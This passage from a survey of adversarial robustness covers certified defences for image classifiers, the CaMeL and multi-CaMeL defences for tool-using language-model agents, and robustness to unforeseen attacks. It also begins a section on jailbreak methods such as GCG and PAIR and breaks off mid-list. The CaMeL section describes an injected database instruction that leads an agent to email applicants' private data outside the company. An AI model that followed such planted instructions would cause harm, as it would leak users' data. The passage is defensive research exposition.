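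### Randomised smoothing

An attacker can usually change an image classifier's answer with alterations too small for people to notice. Randomised smoothing counters this by adding random noise to an image many times over and taking a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection the vote gives. For each image, the defender does the following:

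1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every colour value in each copy.
2. Classify each noisy copy with an ordinary neural network.
3. Return the label with the most votes, or abstain if the vote is too close.
4. Calculate from the vote shares a radius within which no change to the image can alter the winner.

The radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

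Here $p_A$ is the winning label's share of the vote, $p_B$ is the runner-up's, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the colour values, where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the network labels 90% of the noisy copies "panda" and 10% "gibbon". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)\approx-1.28$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64.

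The proof is based on the worst possible network with these vote shares. The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and the network labels 10% of the cloud as gibbon. In the worst case, the whole gibbon region lies on one side of the image, behind a flat boundary. To cut off 10% of the cloud, the boundary must be 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 0.64. If the attacker moves the image 0.5 towards the boundary, 61% of the cloud is still on the panda side. The vote ties only when the image has moved 0.64. Any other arrangement is less favourable to the attacker, so no change smaller than 0.64 can alter the result, however the attacker finds it. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius, because any larger change would fool some network with the same shares.

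The proof holds for any network, but one that classifies noisy images poorly gets low vote shares and small radii. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with random noise added, not on attacks.

The table gives their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. A photograph counts as certified at a given radius if the classifier labels it correctly and the photograph's own radius is at least that large. Within a radius of 1.0, an attacker can change one pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

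| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of the same classifier on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The vote shares are estimates, so a stated radius has a small chance of being too large, at most 0.1% per image in these tests. To keep the chance that low, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds of computing for each photograph. A prediction without a certificate needs only about 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. An attacker can still make the classifier abstain by moving an image, within the radius, to a point where the vote is nearly tied.

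More noise allows larger radii but blurs distinctions the network needs at small radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed model to choose the noise level for each image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, this gave a 20% relative improvement over earlier methods of the same kind at a radius of 0.75. It takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing.

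### What a certificate costs

A model's true robustness lies between its certified accuracy, which is the share of images for which the defender has a proof of robustness, and its attack-tested accuracy, which is the share on which a particular set of attacks failed.

The best scores measured under attack are much higher than the best scores backed by proofs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists models from a public leaderboard whose newest entries date from 2024. When an attacker may change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 8/255, the best of these models still gets 75.3% of pictures right under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares methods with proofs. Under the same limit, the highest score among them is 40.4%, from a specialised design called SortNet,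 and the best conventional network reaches 35.8%.

Much of the gap comes from the size of the networks, because methods that give exact proofs scale poorly to large ones. Melis and colleagues compare two small networks of the same design, one trained only against attacks and the other trained to be provable:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Under AutoAttack | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against attacks only | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
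| For a proof | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |

The provable network is 20 points less accurate than the other network on ordinary pictures and 5 points less accurate under attack, but its proof guarantees that no attack within the limit can lower the 36.7% by more than about one point. The other network has no guaranteed minimum. Its score of zero means that the checking program failed to prove anything about the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds, so those pictures may or may not be safe.

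Interval bound propagation can train a network whose robustness can be proved without using any attacks, though adding them can help. It takes the range of values that each input could have and calculates the resulting range for each neuron, layer by layer. For example, if $x$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3, then $2x-y$ lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible score for the correct label exceeds the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within the limit can make the network choose a wrong label. In the results that Melis and colleagues collect, adding adversarial training to this method raised certified accuracy from 56.0% to 64.4% when colour values could change by up to 2/255, but only from 35.3% to 35.4% at 8/255.

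*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds the guarantee into the network. The network's output can never move further than its input does, so the winning label's lead gives the radius directly, without a vote or any chance that the guarantee is wrong. The largest ImageNet version has two billion parameters and certifies 22.4% of images at a radius of 1.0, well short of the 37% that Cohen and colleagues reached with smoothing. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt certifies 55.8% of images at a radius of 0.42, while Bunzel's best attack-tested model scores 87.3% at 0.5.

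### Separating instructions from data

Distance is a poor way to limit changes to text, since one added sentence can reverse a document's instructions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead limits what injected text can cause. It protects language-model agents that use tools such as email and databases. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal to split an agent into a planner that never reads untrusted text and a reader that has no tools.

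Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, use the example of an employee who asks for a summary of all job applicants to go to Julie on Slack, a messaging service. Someone has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. A single CaMeL agent would start by having its planner, a language model that sees only the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, write a short program along these lines:

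```
records = query_database("all applicants")
summary = reader("Summarise these records", records)
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

The rest of the task then goes as follows:

1. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It stores the records, planted instruction included, where the planner can't see them. It also tags them with their source and with who may read them, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.
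2. The reader, a second language model, summarises the records. It may fall for the planted instruction, but it has no tools, so the most it can do is return a bad summary.
3. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the tags against the owner's security policy, for instance whether Julie may read applicant data.
4. The interpreter sends the summary to Julie. The program has no line that sends email, and nothing in the database can add one.

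It makes no difference how the attacker worded the planted instruction or what search produced it. The policy check matters when untrusted data decides where something goes. If the employee had asked the agent to email each applicant at the address in the database, an attacker could have supplied a false address without changing the plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues then gave the job to three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to query the database and one to send messages. The coordinator pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the applicants' data to the outside address. The system failed even though each agent's own guarantee held. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that if a hierarchy of two or more such agents has any tool that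 returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that users can ask agents to pass results along.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. They tested it on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The table gives attack success rates.

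| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average of five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In the GPT-5.5 row, the zero without CaMeL shows only that the benchmark's attacks failed. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large-scale tests, adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model tested. The zero with multi-CaMeL is explained by a structural argument that also applies to attacks outside the benchmark.

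Agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of multi-step professional tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by 21.6 points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 and 0.85 points, respectively. One reason is that the planner has to write its program before it sees any tool's output, so it needs a full description of what each tool returns. CaMeL was also much slower than defences that only filter or reword text when *ToolFence* (2026) reran it on AgentDojo.

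*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out a gap in how CaMeL tracks data. When a program skips a branch, CaMeL does not tag the variables that the branch would have changed. For example, if a program sets a flag only when an applicant has a criminal record, an unset flag reveals that the applicant has none, but it carries no tag marking it as private. *CaMeLoT* proposes a successor that checks a plan before it runs, whereas CaMeL checks each tool call as it happens.

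### Security against every efficient attacker

Cryptographers have long defined security over all attackers at once. In one standard definition, which goes back to work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the early 1980s, the attacker $A$ chooses two messages of equal length. A coin toss decides which of them the defender encrypts, and the attacker sees the result and guesses which it was. A cipher with keys of length $n$ is secure if every efficient attacker satisfies

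$$\left|\Pr[A\text{ guesses correctly}]-\tfrac12\right|\le \mathrm{negl}(n)$$

An attacker is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of $n$, and $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

Cryptographers prove claims about every possible $A$ by showing how to turn any successful attacker into a solution to a problem they believe is hard. A stream cipher, for example, stretches a short key into a long string of random-looking bits and combines them with the message. If the bits were truly random, the encrypted message would reveal only its length, even to an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose a program chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one picked at random, and guesses which it was. If it is right 60% of the time against the stream cipher, it can be used to tell the cipher's bits from truly random ones. A tester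 encrypts one of the two messages with the bits in question and checks the program's guess, which is right 60% of the time with the cipher's bits and 50% with random ones. So if no efficient program can tell the two kinds of bits apart, no efficient attacker can reach 60%. The proof uses only the attacker's inputs and outputs, so it doesn't depend on the attacker's algorithm.

Nobody has proved that any cipher's bits are this hard to tell from random ones, and a proof would settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Cryptographers rely on such assumptions largely because decades of attempts to refute them have failed. They also choose key lengths by estimating how long the best known attacks would take. Cryptographers therefore still need to know about attacks, but only on a few widely studied mathematical problems, and engineers who use a cipher can rely on other people's attempts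 to solve them.

Such assumptions can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis held that the logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time, and many arguments that other problems are hard assumed it and have now lost that support. But standard encryption relies on different assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and a method that beats exponential time can still be far too slow to help an attacker.

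### Attacks outside the limits

All of these defenders had to know which changes an attacker may make, but not the algorithm the attacker uses to find them. In smoothing, for example, the defender picks the type of noise to suit the permitted changes, and Gaussian noise suits changes measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. Montasser and colleagues observe that researchers would like protection against every change that looks natural or that people can't see, but often settle for simple distance limits, partly because they need limits they can write down.

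A certified radius can exclude changes too small to see. An ImageNet photograph usually has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 in total. Brightening every value by one step out of 255 is invisible, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255\approx1.52$, which is outside a certified radius of 1.0. The classifier very probably gives the same answer for the brighter photograph, but the certificate doesn't prove it. The cropped and blurred images on the phishing pages that NIST describes would be much further outside.

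A certificate also shows only that the answer stays the same near a given input, and the answer may be wrong. If an attacker has already altered a picture far past the point where the model starts to answer "gibbon", smoothing may certify "gibbon" with a large radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users told that a system's robustness is "guaranteed" may expect more than the mathematics provides, and that this expectation is a security risk.

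For many harms, nobody can write down a limit. No formula separates a request that would help someone make a poison from a similar one by a toxicology student. CaMeL avoids the problem by restricting actions, which a program can check, and not the meaning of text. It therefore can't stop planted text from making Julie's summary false. It doesn't address jailbreaks either, since it treats the user as trustworthy. Even ciphers have been vulnerable to attacks that their security definitions didn't cover. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker could work out secret keys by measuring how long a computer took to use them.

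Supporters of certification accept that its limits are narrow. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) treats resistance to small changes as a minimum requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses, and argues that certification ends the cat-and-mouse game between attacks and defences. A threat model is also usually easier to state than a list of algorithms, and it goes out of date more slowly. A certificate that Cohen and colleagues issued in 2019 covers every attack invented since, within its stated limits and with no retraining, whereas later attackers broke many of the uncertified defences of that period.

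CaMeL's threat model became outdated sooner. It assumes that the user is trustworthy, and about a year and a half later Peters-Gill and colleagues showed, with a proof and a working attack, that this assumption fails when the user is another agent. One new rule about what agents may pass to each other fixed the problem, and it covers every planted instruction, whatever the wording. A defender with a guarantee can still use attacks to look for moves that the threat model omits.

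## Image classifiers tested on attacks they were not trained on

Most classifiers that resist attacks have no certificate. Their developers trained them against one kind of attack, and only experiments can show how well they resist others. The oldest and best-controlled measurements come from image classifiers, mostly between 2017 and 2022, because experimenters can vary the attack while keeping the images and the network the same.

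### Three ways to measure a change

Many of these experiments limit the attacker by a norm, which is a measure of the size of a change. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean distance that also appears in randomised smoothing, and the $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of all the changes, ignoring their signs. Take a picture of four grey pixels with brightness from 0 to 255:

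| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten all four pixels by 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Brighten one pixel by 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The two changes are the same size in $\ell_1$, but the second is four times as large in $\ell_\infty$. In a full photograph with 150,528 colour values, an $\ell_2$ limit of 2,400 lets an attacker change every value by 6 steps, or 88 values by the full 255. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16 allows a larger change to the whole photograph but no change of more than 16 steps to any one value.

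### The same limits, a different algorithm

Early adversarial training failed to transfer even between attacks that were allowed the same changes to a picture. On CIFAR-10, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on the one-step fast gradient sign method classified no pictures correctly under projected gradient descent with the same limit. A single step finds a damaging change only if the loss keeps rising in the direction of the gradient. Training can therefore change the shape of the loss near each picture so that the single step does no harm, even though damaging changes remain close by. Researchers call this gradient masking. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, state that training on weak attacks gives no robustness.

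Training against projected gradient descent worked much better. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) tested CIFAR-10 networks with AutoAttack, which could change each colour value by up to 8/255. An ordinary network classified none of the attacked images correctly, while one trained against projected gradient descent classified 49% correctly. AutoAttack includes a search that uses no gradients, so the protection extended to an algorithm quite unlike the one used in training. Within a fixed threat model, the defender therefore needed to train against a strong search algorithm, but not the attacker's own.

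### Eight kinds of distortion

Transfer is much less reliable when the permitted changes differ. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard design, on 100 ImageNet categories and tested them on 32 attacks of five types. Later that year, their *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* widened the study to eight attack types and 48 hardened networks. Three types limit changes using the norms above. The elastic attack warps the picture by moving its pixels, and the JPEG attack alters the frequencies that a JPEG file stores. The other three cover parts of the picture with fog, snowflakes or a striped texture called Gabor noise. All eight use gradients to make the distortion as damaging as possible.

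Comparing attacks is awkward because a size of 8 means something different for each. At small sizes, one network trained against $\ell_2$ attacks seemed to resist the elastic attack, and at large sizes it did not. The 2019 benchmark, ImageNet-UA, therefore scores a network against each attack $A$ at six sizes $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_6$:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

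Acc is the network's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy at that attack size among networks trained against the same attack. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for example, ATA averaged 60% over the six sizes and an ordinary network's accuracy averaged about 4%, which gives the ordinary network a score of 7.3. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) explains that a network scoring near 100 does about as well as one whose developer knew the attack beforehand. The shortfall from 100 roughly measures how much that knowledge would have helped.

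The table compares networks that Kang and colleagues trained against different attacks.

| Trained against (largest size) | Score against that attack | Score against $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7.3 |
| $\ell_\infty$ (16) | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| $\ell_2$ (2,400) | 88.5 | 79.6 |
| $\ell_1$ (306,000) | 87 | 59 |
| Elastic (8) | 91 | 31 |

The four hardened networks did about equally well against the attacks they were trained on, but their resistance to $\ell_\infty$ attacks varied widely. Transfer also depended on direction, as the $\ell_2$ network scored 79.6 against $\ell_\infty$ attacks while the $\ell_\infty$ network scored 60.0 against $\ell_2$ attacks.

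Training against larger distortions of one type sometimes reduced resistance to other attacks. When the maximum perturbation size in $\ell_\infty$ training rose from 4 to 32, the score against $\ell_\infty$ rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the six attacks other than $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ fell from 42.3 to 31.8. In their first study, Kang and colleagues found that training against large elastic distortions lowered accuracy against every other type of attack.

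Training against $\ell_2$ attacks gave the highest average over those six attacks of any single-norm training, 50.7, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary network. By this measure, a defender who knew only $\ell_2$ attacks did about half as well as one who knew each attack could. Training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ together took twice the computing and raised the average only to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits instead of attacks, raised a ResNet-50's average from 13.2 to 23.2.

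### The revised benchmark

A larger team rebuilt the benchmark in 2023. The new version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019, revised 2023) includes 19 attacks, eight of which form the main test. The additions include coloured polygons laid over the picture and a pattern like wood grain. The new score is the average accuracy under the eight attacks, and defenders may not train on any of them.

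| Network | Trained against | Unaltered pictures | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 4/255 | Eight unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nothing | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$ | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Nothing | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ViT-base | $\ell_\infty$ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | Nothing | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

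DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge set of unlabelled pictures and never against an attack, has the highest score. ConvNeXt-V2 also beats both hardened ResNets on the unforeseen attacks, yet it misclassifies every picture under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. Better general training can therefore improve robustness to unforeseen attacks more than training against attacks does, at least when the hardened network is small and old. Even DINOv2, though, misclassifies nearly three attacked pictures in four.

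Combining adversarial training with PixMix, another method that alters training pictures without attacking them, worked better than either alone. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, PixMix scored 15.0%, adversarial training with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 scored 37.3%, and the combination scored 45.1%.

A published attack does not stay unforeseen for long, because any developer can then pick a method that does well against it. *Lagrangian Objective Function Leads to Improved Unforeseen Attack Generalization in Adversarial Training* (2021) already used attacks from the 2019 suite as its "unseen" tests. Kaufmann and colleagues leave 11 attacks out of the main test, partly so that developers can tune their defences on those.

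### When two defences conflict

Tramèr and Boneh proved that resistance to one attack can rule out resistance to another. In their example, each input has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are mostly random noise but each slightly correlated with the label.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong feature, with a value of 1, and 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the direction of the label with a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features averages 200 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the correct label about 98% of the time. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who can shift every feature by 0.04 can move the average sum from 200 to −200, but can only lower the strong feature from 1 to 0.96. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from 1 to −1, but can move the sum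 by at most 2.

A classifier that relies on the strong feature therefore resists the $\ell_\infty$ attacker but not the $\ell_1$ attacker, and one that relies on the weak features does the opposite. Combining the two kinds of feature does not solve the problem, because Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's error rates under these two attacks average at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

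The conflict between defences is less extreme on real pictures. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks withstood them on 71.0% of pictures, but withstood both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks on only 16.4%. Training on whichever attack did more damage to each picture raised accuracy against both to 61.1%. If there were no conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2%, the accuracy against $\ell_1$ attacks of a network trained only on them. A network trained against small rotations and shifts classified no pictures correctly under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Training against both these shifts and rotations and $\ell_\infty$ attacks raised accuracy against both to 65.7%.

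Attackers can also combine distortions. Tramèr and Boneh found that training networks against both rotation and $\ell_\infty$ attacks separately did not fully protect them against a mixture of the two. When the attack used part of each budget on the same picture, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%, and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%.

A subtler version of the early one-step failure also occurred on MNIST. Most pixels in these pictures are black, and networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks learned to ignore any brightness below a threshold just above the largest change the attacker could make to a pixel. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attacker can brighten a few pixels past the threshold, but the gradient is zero below it, so attacks that follow gradients don't find these changes. A network trained against all three norms also learned this thresholding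 and appeared to resist gradient attacks, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that need no gradients. The defender had attack access for every norm, but the training attacks could no longer find the network's remaining weaknesses.

### Training against changes people cannot see

A defender can also widen the threat model without adding attacks one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover every change too small for people to notice. Nobody can calculate exactly what people notice, so they used an existing approximation called LPIPS. It runs two pictures through a neural network, records how strongly the units in each layer respond, rescales these responses and measures the Euclidean distance between the two pictures' responses.

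To check whether LPIPS distance could stand in for human perception, they showed people pairs of pictures, each for one second, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three sizes, the average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference. Perceptual adversarial training uses the usual min–max formula, but permits any picture within a chosen LPIPS distance of the original.

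The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories. The spatial attack bends the picture, and the last column counts only pictures that the classifier labels correctly under all five attacks.

| Trained against | Unaltered | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | JPEG | Spatial | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
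| $\ell_2$ | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Spatial | 77.1% | 2.6% | 1.2% | 3.7% | 65.3% | 2.9% | 0.6% |
| Perceptual changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The perceptually trained network did best on the combined test without training on any of the five attacks. One version withstood every attack for 27.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 21.4% for a network trained directly on those attacks. But that version classified only 71.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.0% for the directly trained network. A second version classified 82.4% of unaltered pictures correctly but had almost no advantage over direct training on the combined test.

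Networks are also still far from robust within the perceptual threat model itself. The strongest perceptual attack that Laidlaw and colleagues devised cut the best network's accuracy to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet categories.

### A bound on the loss of robustness

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal point out in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) that the perceptual attack already covers much of what the five "unseen" attacks can do, so they propose a stricter definition of "unforeseen". Let $S(x)$ be the versions of picture $x$ that the defender allows for in training, and $T(x)$ those the real attacker can produce. The attacker is foreseen if $T(x)$ lies within $S(x)$, and unforeseen if $T(x)$ contains everything in $S(x)$ and more.

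A classifier $f$ has two parts, $h$, which turns a picture into a list of features, and $g$, which turns the features into a score for each label. Dai and colleagues define the variation of the features as

$$\mathcal{V}(h,T)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{x_1,x_2\in T(x)}\lVert h(x_1)-h(x_2)\rVert_2$$

This is the furthest apart that an attacker can push the features of two versions of the same picture, averaged over pictures. If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses under the two threat models, then

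$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,\mathcal{V}(h,T)$$

Here $\sigma$ limits how fast the scores can change with the features, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores. The most damaging version of a picture in $S$ and the most damaging version in $T$ both belong to $T$, so their features can't be further apart than the maximum in the definition. The scores therefore differ by at most $\sigma$ times that distance, and the losses by at most $\rho\sigma$ times that distance. If $\rho=1$, $\sigma=2$ and the variation is 0.2, an unforeseen attacker can raise the average loss by at most 0.4.

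The defender cannot calculate $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ without knowing $T$, but can calculate $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$. Dai and colleagues call a rule that bounds $\mathcal{V}(h,T)$ in terms of $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$ an expansion function. They proved that one exists when the features are a well-behaved linear function of the picture, $S$ is a norm limit and $T$ adds another norm limit. In that case, the bound is a constant times $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$. If $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, $\mathcal{V}(h,S)$ is zero for every network and gives no information about other attacks. A defender who uses this method therefore needs some set of permitted changes to start from, but does not need the real attacker's set or algorithm.

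Their training method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training:

$$\min_{f=g\circ h}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x'')\rVert_2\Big]$$

The first term is the worst-case loss on each training picture. The second is the feature variation on that picture, weighted by $\lambda$. The defender estimates the second maximum by running projected gradient descent on two altered copies at once, pushing their features apart. In the main experiments, $h$ is the whole network, so the penalty applies to the final scores.

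The next table shows the accuracy of ResNet-18 networks without and with the penalty. The last column counts pictures that withstand the training attack, larger norm-limited attacks, bending and recolouring. CIFAR-100 has 100 categories of small pictures, and ImageNette is an easy ten-category subset of ImageNet.

| Data and training attack | Unaltered | Training attack | Spatial | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
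| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 88.5% → 85.2% | 66.7% → 67.4% | 0.8% → 34.4% | 0.3% → 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 82.8% → 72.9% | 47.5% → 48.8% | 4.4% → 18.6% | 2.5% → 12.6% |
| ImageNette, $\ell_\infty$ | 80.6% → 78.0% | 49.6% → 50.8% | 34.3% → 42.4% | 25.7% → 31.8% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 54.9% → 49.0% | 22.7% → 25.0% | 4.0% → 5.0% | 2.4% → 3.5% |

The penalty improves transfer in every row but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by up to ten points. It works especially well with perceptual training, where it slightly improved that accuracy and raised accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the same combination on 100 ImageNet categories against their own unforeseen attacks. The best norm-trained network scored 22.6%, perceptual training 26.2% and perceptual training with the penalty 29.5%.

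Dai and colleagues warn that their bound can be loose and that nobody has proved that expansion functions exist for neural networks. They measured variation in 315 saved networks for each of two training attacks, and a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the results in every case they tried. Those cases involved only $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ limits, so the measurements don't explain the large gain against spatial attacks.

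### Hardened models as sources of attacks

Hardening also affects how well attacks made on one model work on another. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, adversarially trained 36 network designs. To test transfer, they made attacks on four small designs and tried them on eight larger ones, using an ordinary and a hardened version of each. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked ImageNet pictures, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

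| Attack made on | Ordinary targets | Hardened targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Hardened networks | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Hardened networks resisted attacks from ordinary networks fairly well but did worst against attacks from other hardened networks. Awad and colleagues suggest that hardened networks come to rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture, so an attack that disrupts those parts works on many networks. In their example, a hardened network relied on an ostrich's head, body and legs, while an ordinary one relied on feather texture and background.

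The attacks could change colour values by up to 16/255, eight times the limit used in training, so the result may not hold for the smaller attacks that the targets were trained to resist. Still, it suggests that a defender without access to the attacker's program could generate strong test attacks using any public hardened model. An attacker can do the same, and a developer who tests only with attacks generated using ordinary networks will overestimate the target's robustness.

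### What distance predicts

Norms are a reasonable guide to how well a defence transfers when one attack limit contains another. An $\ell_2$ limit of 2,400 includes every change within an $\ell_\infty$ distance of 6, which may be why $\ell_2$ training protects well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16 excludes any large change to a single pixel, and $\ell_\infty$ training protects less well against $\ell_2$ attacks.

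Norms are a much poorer measure of other distortions. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel can greatly change thousands of pixel values, though the shirt looks the same. Laidlaw and colleagues found that attacks people noticed about equally often had very different $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ sizes but similar LPIPS distances. A norm limit large enough to include them all would be too large for training to succeed. But Kang and colleagues found that $\ell_2$ training also helped considerably against elastic distortion, snow and Gabor noise, so containment within the norm limit isn't the whole explanation for transfer.

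Images may be an easy case for defenders. Colour values vary almost continuously, so gradients can guide the defender's search, whereas language models read discrete words. A small enough change to an image also leaves its correct label the same. The classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so anyone can tell whether an attack worked, while someone has to judge whether a language model's answer is harmful. But images may be harder in one way, because these classifiers had to label every picture, whereas a language model can refuse a doubtful request.

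## Language models tested on attacks they were not trained on

Researchers have compared attacks on language models by what they share, such as the search method, where in the prompt the attacker writes, the tricks used, or the effect on the model's internal state. The distance between prompts is little help, because two prompts with hardly a word in common can rely on the same trick. Most of these studies train a model on some attacks, or on none, and then test it on others chosen in advance.

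Two attacks recur in this work. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) adds a short string of tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) to a request. It uses the target model's gradients to decide which token to replace next, so it needs access to the model's parameters. The finished string usually looks like gibberish. PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request, read the target model's reply and try again, so it needs access only to the replies.

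### Different searches, same permitted moves

The closest equivalent to the image experiments comes from Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They turned language models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers that sort text into two categories, such as spam and legitimate email. A classifier's mistakes are easier to count than a chatbot's. The attacker could add tokens to the end of a message but not change anything else, and looked for these tokens in one of three ways:

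- The random attack adds ten random tokens and, if they fail, tries ten others until its budget runs out.
- BEAST builds a string of 25 tokens one at a time. At each step it holds seven partial strings, tries seven continuations of each, and keeps the best seven of the 49. It needs no gradients.
- GCG starts with ten arbitrary tokens and improves them one replacement at a time.

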